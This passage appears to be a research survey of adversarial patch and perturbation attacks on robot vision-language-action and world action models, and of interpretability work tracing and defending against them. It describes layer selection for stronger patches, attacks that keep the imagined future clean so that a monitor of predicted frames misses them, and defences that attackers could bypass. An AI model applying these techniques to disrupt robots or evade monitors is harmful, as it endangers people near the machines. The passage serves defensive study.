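
δy ≈ (1/√d) Σⱼ aⱼ(q·δkⱼ)(vⱼ − y) + Σⱼ aⱼδvⱼ

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A changed key matters only if the change lines up with the query, and a changed value only as far as the token receives attention.

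Wu and colleagues therefore score each image token by its attention weight times the length of its value vector, aⱼ‖vⱼ‖. For every layer, they optimise a trial patch for 100 steps and measure how much the largest 0.5% of these scores grow. They then select the layers where these scores grow most and train a new patch on them for 10,000 steps.

Attribution selected the routes, and Wu and colleagues tested whether this made the attack stronger. The table shows FastWAM's success rate on LIBERO-Long for different ways of choosing three layers, with everything else kept the same. A lower success rate means a stronger attack.

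| Choice of layers | First run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attention × value | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Evenly spaced | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Largest change in keys and values | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| Random set 1 | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| Random set 2 | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Random set 3 | 25.0% | 15.7% |

This is better evidence that attribution helps an attacker than any of the attention-based attacks on VLAs, because it includes comparisons with both random choices and a rival score. However, there were only three random sets, and results for the second set ranged from 5.5% to 65.5% between runs. Choosing layers by the size of the internal change, which is what EDPA maximises, did worse than spacing them evenly.

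The score also differs from an ordinary attribution because Wu and colleagues compute it with a partly optimised patch in view. It therefore measures how much an attacker can change a layer's contribution, which is closer to what the four-input example called leverage than to contribution.

It is less clear that multiplying by the value vector matters. Over all 30 layers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the strength of a full attack on each layer, compared with 0.51 for attention alone. In a separate analysis, the change in the values alone reached 0.53, which Wu and colleagues describe as a limited association. Their score therefore ranks the full set of layers no better than the simpler measures do, although its top three layers were an excellent choice.

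With five layers, FastWAM's success fell from 92.4% to zero. The same method lowered success only from 92.4% to 87.2% on LingBot-VA and from 96.8% to 89.2% on Cosmos Policy, where UADA and DRIFT did equally well. On a real arm running FastWAM, a patch added digitally to the camera image made all 30 trials across three tasks fail, but that test didn't compare other choices of layers.

Wu and colleagues also built a defence that weakens unusually strong contributions from image tokens. Applying it to all 30 layers cut clean success from 93.5% to 53.0%. Applying it only to the five layers where trial patches changed the action most left clean success at 93.5% and raised success under attack from 1.3% to 87.5%. As with *Detect and Suppress*, a narrow intervention harms clean performance far less than a broad one. Wu and colleagues tested their defence only on fixed patches. An attacker can compute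 gradients through it, so it may work less well against patches designed to evade it.

### SteerTrace: restoring parts of an attacked run

Whereas PASA-KV uses internal scores to build an attack, *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the attack first and then traces it through eight world action models. The attacker needs white-box access to find the perturbation, which is bounded (ε = 4/255) and the same for every frame, task and camera. It pushes one action number towards a*, the highest value in the data. On LIBERO, success fell to zero on three of the four models tested and to between 2% and 11% on LingBot-VA, while random noise of the same size left success at 52% or more.

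Because the attack has a target, Dai and colleagues can measure how much of it an intervention undoes. With a for the clean action and ã for the attacked one, the targeted effect is

T = |a* − a| − |a* − ã|, averaged over the action chunk

Suppose the target is 1, the clean action 0.1 and the attacked action 0.7. Then T = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If restoring some activations to their clean values brings the action back to 0.25, T drops to 0.15, so the intervention removes 75% of the effect.

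Most world action models predict future frames as they run, and in five of the eight, the action tokens have access to that prediction. An attack can then affect the action through the current-frame tokens or the predicted-future tokens. Dai and colleagues restored each group in turn to its clean values, and also inserted future tokens from an attacked run into a clean one. Restoring the future tokens removed 61% to 94% of the attack's effect, and they conclude that the attack acts mostly through the predicted future.

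For four of the models, their results can be broken down further, because restoring the current frame in an attacked run gives the same mixture as inserting the attacked future into a clean run. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the effect each group produces alone and how much appears only when both are attacked. In the second version of the attack, the attacker also keeps the imagined future close to the clean one.

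| Model | Attack | Future alone | Current frame alone | Only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM-Joint | Standard | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| FastWAM-Joint | Clean-looking future | 1% | 88% | 11% |
| Faster-WAM | Standard | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Faster-WAM | Clean-looking future | 13% | 85% | 2% |
| OpenWAM-MUT | Standard | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| OpenWAM-MUT | Clean-looking future | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| OpenWAM-ASV | Standard | 90% | 6% | 4% |
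| OpenWAM-ASV | Clean-looking future | 91% | 7% | 2% |

The conclusion fits OpenWAM-ASV well but not OpenWAM-MUT, where the current frame alone has a larger effect than the future alone. More importantly for a defender, the route can change with the attacker's constraints. When the attacker has to keep the future looking normal, three of the four models fail through the current frame instead.

A person or program checking the imagined future for trouble would miss this second attack. Dai and colleagues ran FastWAM-Joint from 200 starting states and compared its imagined frames with what the robot then did. In 93% of cases, the imagined future looked more like the clean movement than like the movement the robot made, although the gripper ended up 13.3 cm off course on average.

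### A few neurons and many directions

Dai and colleagues then looked for individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the middle of a layer. They ranked the neurons by attribution patching, then checked the ranking by restoring the top 1,024 on other frames. This check matters because such estimates failed badly on π0.5. The top 1,024 make up 0.36% of the neurons in the layers studied, and restoring them removed 72% to 96% of the effect in six of the eight models. Restoring the same number of random neurons removed at most 4%, and restoring those whose activations changed most removed far less than restoring the top-ranked ones.

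Restoring neurons is not yet a defence, because it requires each neuron's value on the clean version of the same frame, which a robot under attack doesn't have. The relevant neurons also change with the attack. On FastWAM-Joint and Faster-WAM, restoring the set found for one version of the attack removed only 16% to 35% of the other version's effect. A defence that protects a fixed set of neurons could therefore fail if the attacker changes the loss.

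A similar analysis of directions in the activation vectors gives a less clear result. Dai and colleagues ranked the directions by their share of the total squared change. The first accounts for 41% to 66% of the change but produces at most 7% of the effect on its own. Directions 2 to 16 account for only 11% to 18%, yet removing them cancels 96% to 99% of the effect in seven models. When they kept only the first 64 directions, just 4% to 18% of the effect remained in those models. The attack needs directions 2 to 16, which Dai and colleagues say carry the effect, but it evidently needs many others as well.

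All these interventions measure the predicted actions. Dai and colleagues did not test whether restoring the neurons lets the robot complete its task.

### Activations from another task

Grant and colleagues used activations from a different task instead of from a clean copy of the same frame. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them into its action expert while the robot had a different scene and instruction. They reasoned that the policy should look for the cup in the new scene if it represents the task as "pick up the cup", but repeat the old path if it replays a movement.

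The policy repeated the old path. Excluding near-ties, π0.5's actions were closer to those of the old task than the new one 99.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. On a real UR10e arm, the robot did the old task in 26 of 26 trials in one test and 18 of 26 in another. When the object was moved by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

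Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, but their experiment supports this less clearly than it seems to. They overwrote the activations of every action token in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, which are the last two layers if the count starts at zero. By then the network has largely computed the movement, so inserting those activations would replay the old path even in a policy that had first located the object. Without the insertion, the arm did go to the moved object. Inserting activations at earlier layers, before the policy has computed the movement, would be a better test.

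They also cite a benchmark in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after objects moved slightly. This is more direct evidence that these policies depend on familiar positions, but it does not show what their features represent.

### Does a feature that signals failure cause it?

MIND uses its named features to detect ordinary failures. At each step, it records which features are active, how long they have been active and how often they switch on and off. A simple model then turns these records into a failure score. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues caused failures in π0.5 by moving and turning the objects. The monitor caught 99% of these failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts. On a real robot, it did little better than chance, perhaps because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds.

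Many of the signals MIND uses are consequences of the failure. If the gripper misses the bowl, the feature for "bowl grasped" stays inactive. This is a good sign of trouble, but activating the feature would not put the bowl in the gripper. Ahmed and colleagues present MIND as a way to understand failures. They did not try to prevent any by changing the features, or test MIND on adversarial attacks.

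Clamping a feature that predicts an action can make that action less frequent. On π0.5, clamping the feature labeled as movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Another feature's closest label was −x, although it fired mostly when the arm was not moving along −x. Clamping it raised the share of +x steps to 100% and made every task attempt fail. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with probes trained on labels, so the autoencoder did not cause it.

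For example, suppose a network computes a movement as 2u − s, where u is the intended movement and s is a second feature that equals u on every ordinary frame. The movement then equals s on those frames, so s predicts it perfectly. But raising s by 1 while u stays the same lowers the movement by 1.

*Detect and Suppress* provides partial evidence that the feature it identifies is a cause of the attack's harm. Suppressing the feature raised success somewhat, and by more than suppressing randomly chosen features from later layers, though some of those also raised success. But Horiba and colleagues chose the feature by correlation, which cannot establish whether the attack does its harm through the feature or the feature merely responds to an unusual pattern in the image. Their suppression also changes every token and affects parts of the feature that the policy needs.

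Attacking a single feature may not be enough to disrupt a policy. Grant and colleagues found that removing one had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, probably because several features share the same information. However, Jin and colleagues report that they made OpenVLA and π0.5 fail more often by suppressing features that track events in the robot's behaviour.

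Dai and colleagues' method would test the patch feature's role more directly. In simulation, one can compute the policy's activations with and without the patch at every step. Setting only this feature to its clean value for each token, with the patch present, would show how much of the harm depends on it. Setting the feature to its attacked value on clean images would show whether it alone can make the robot fail.
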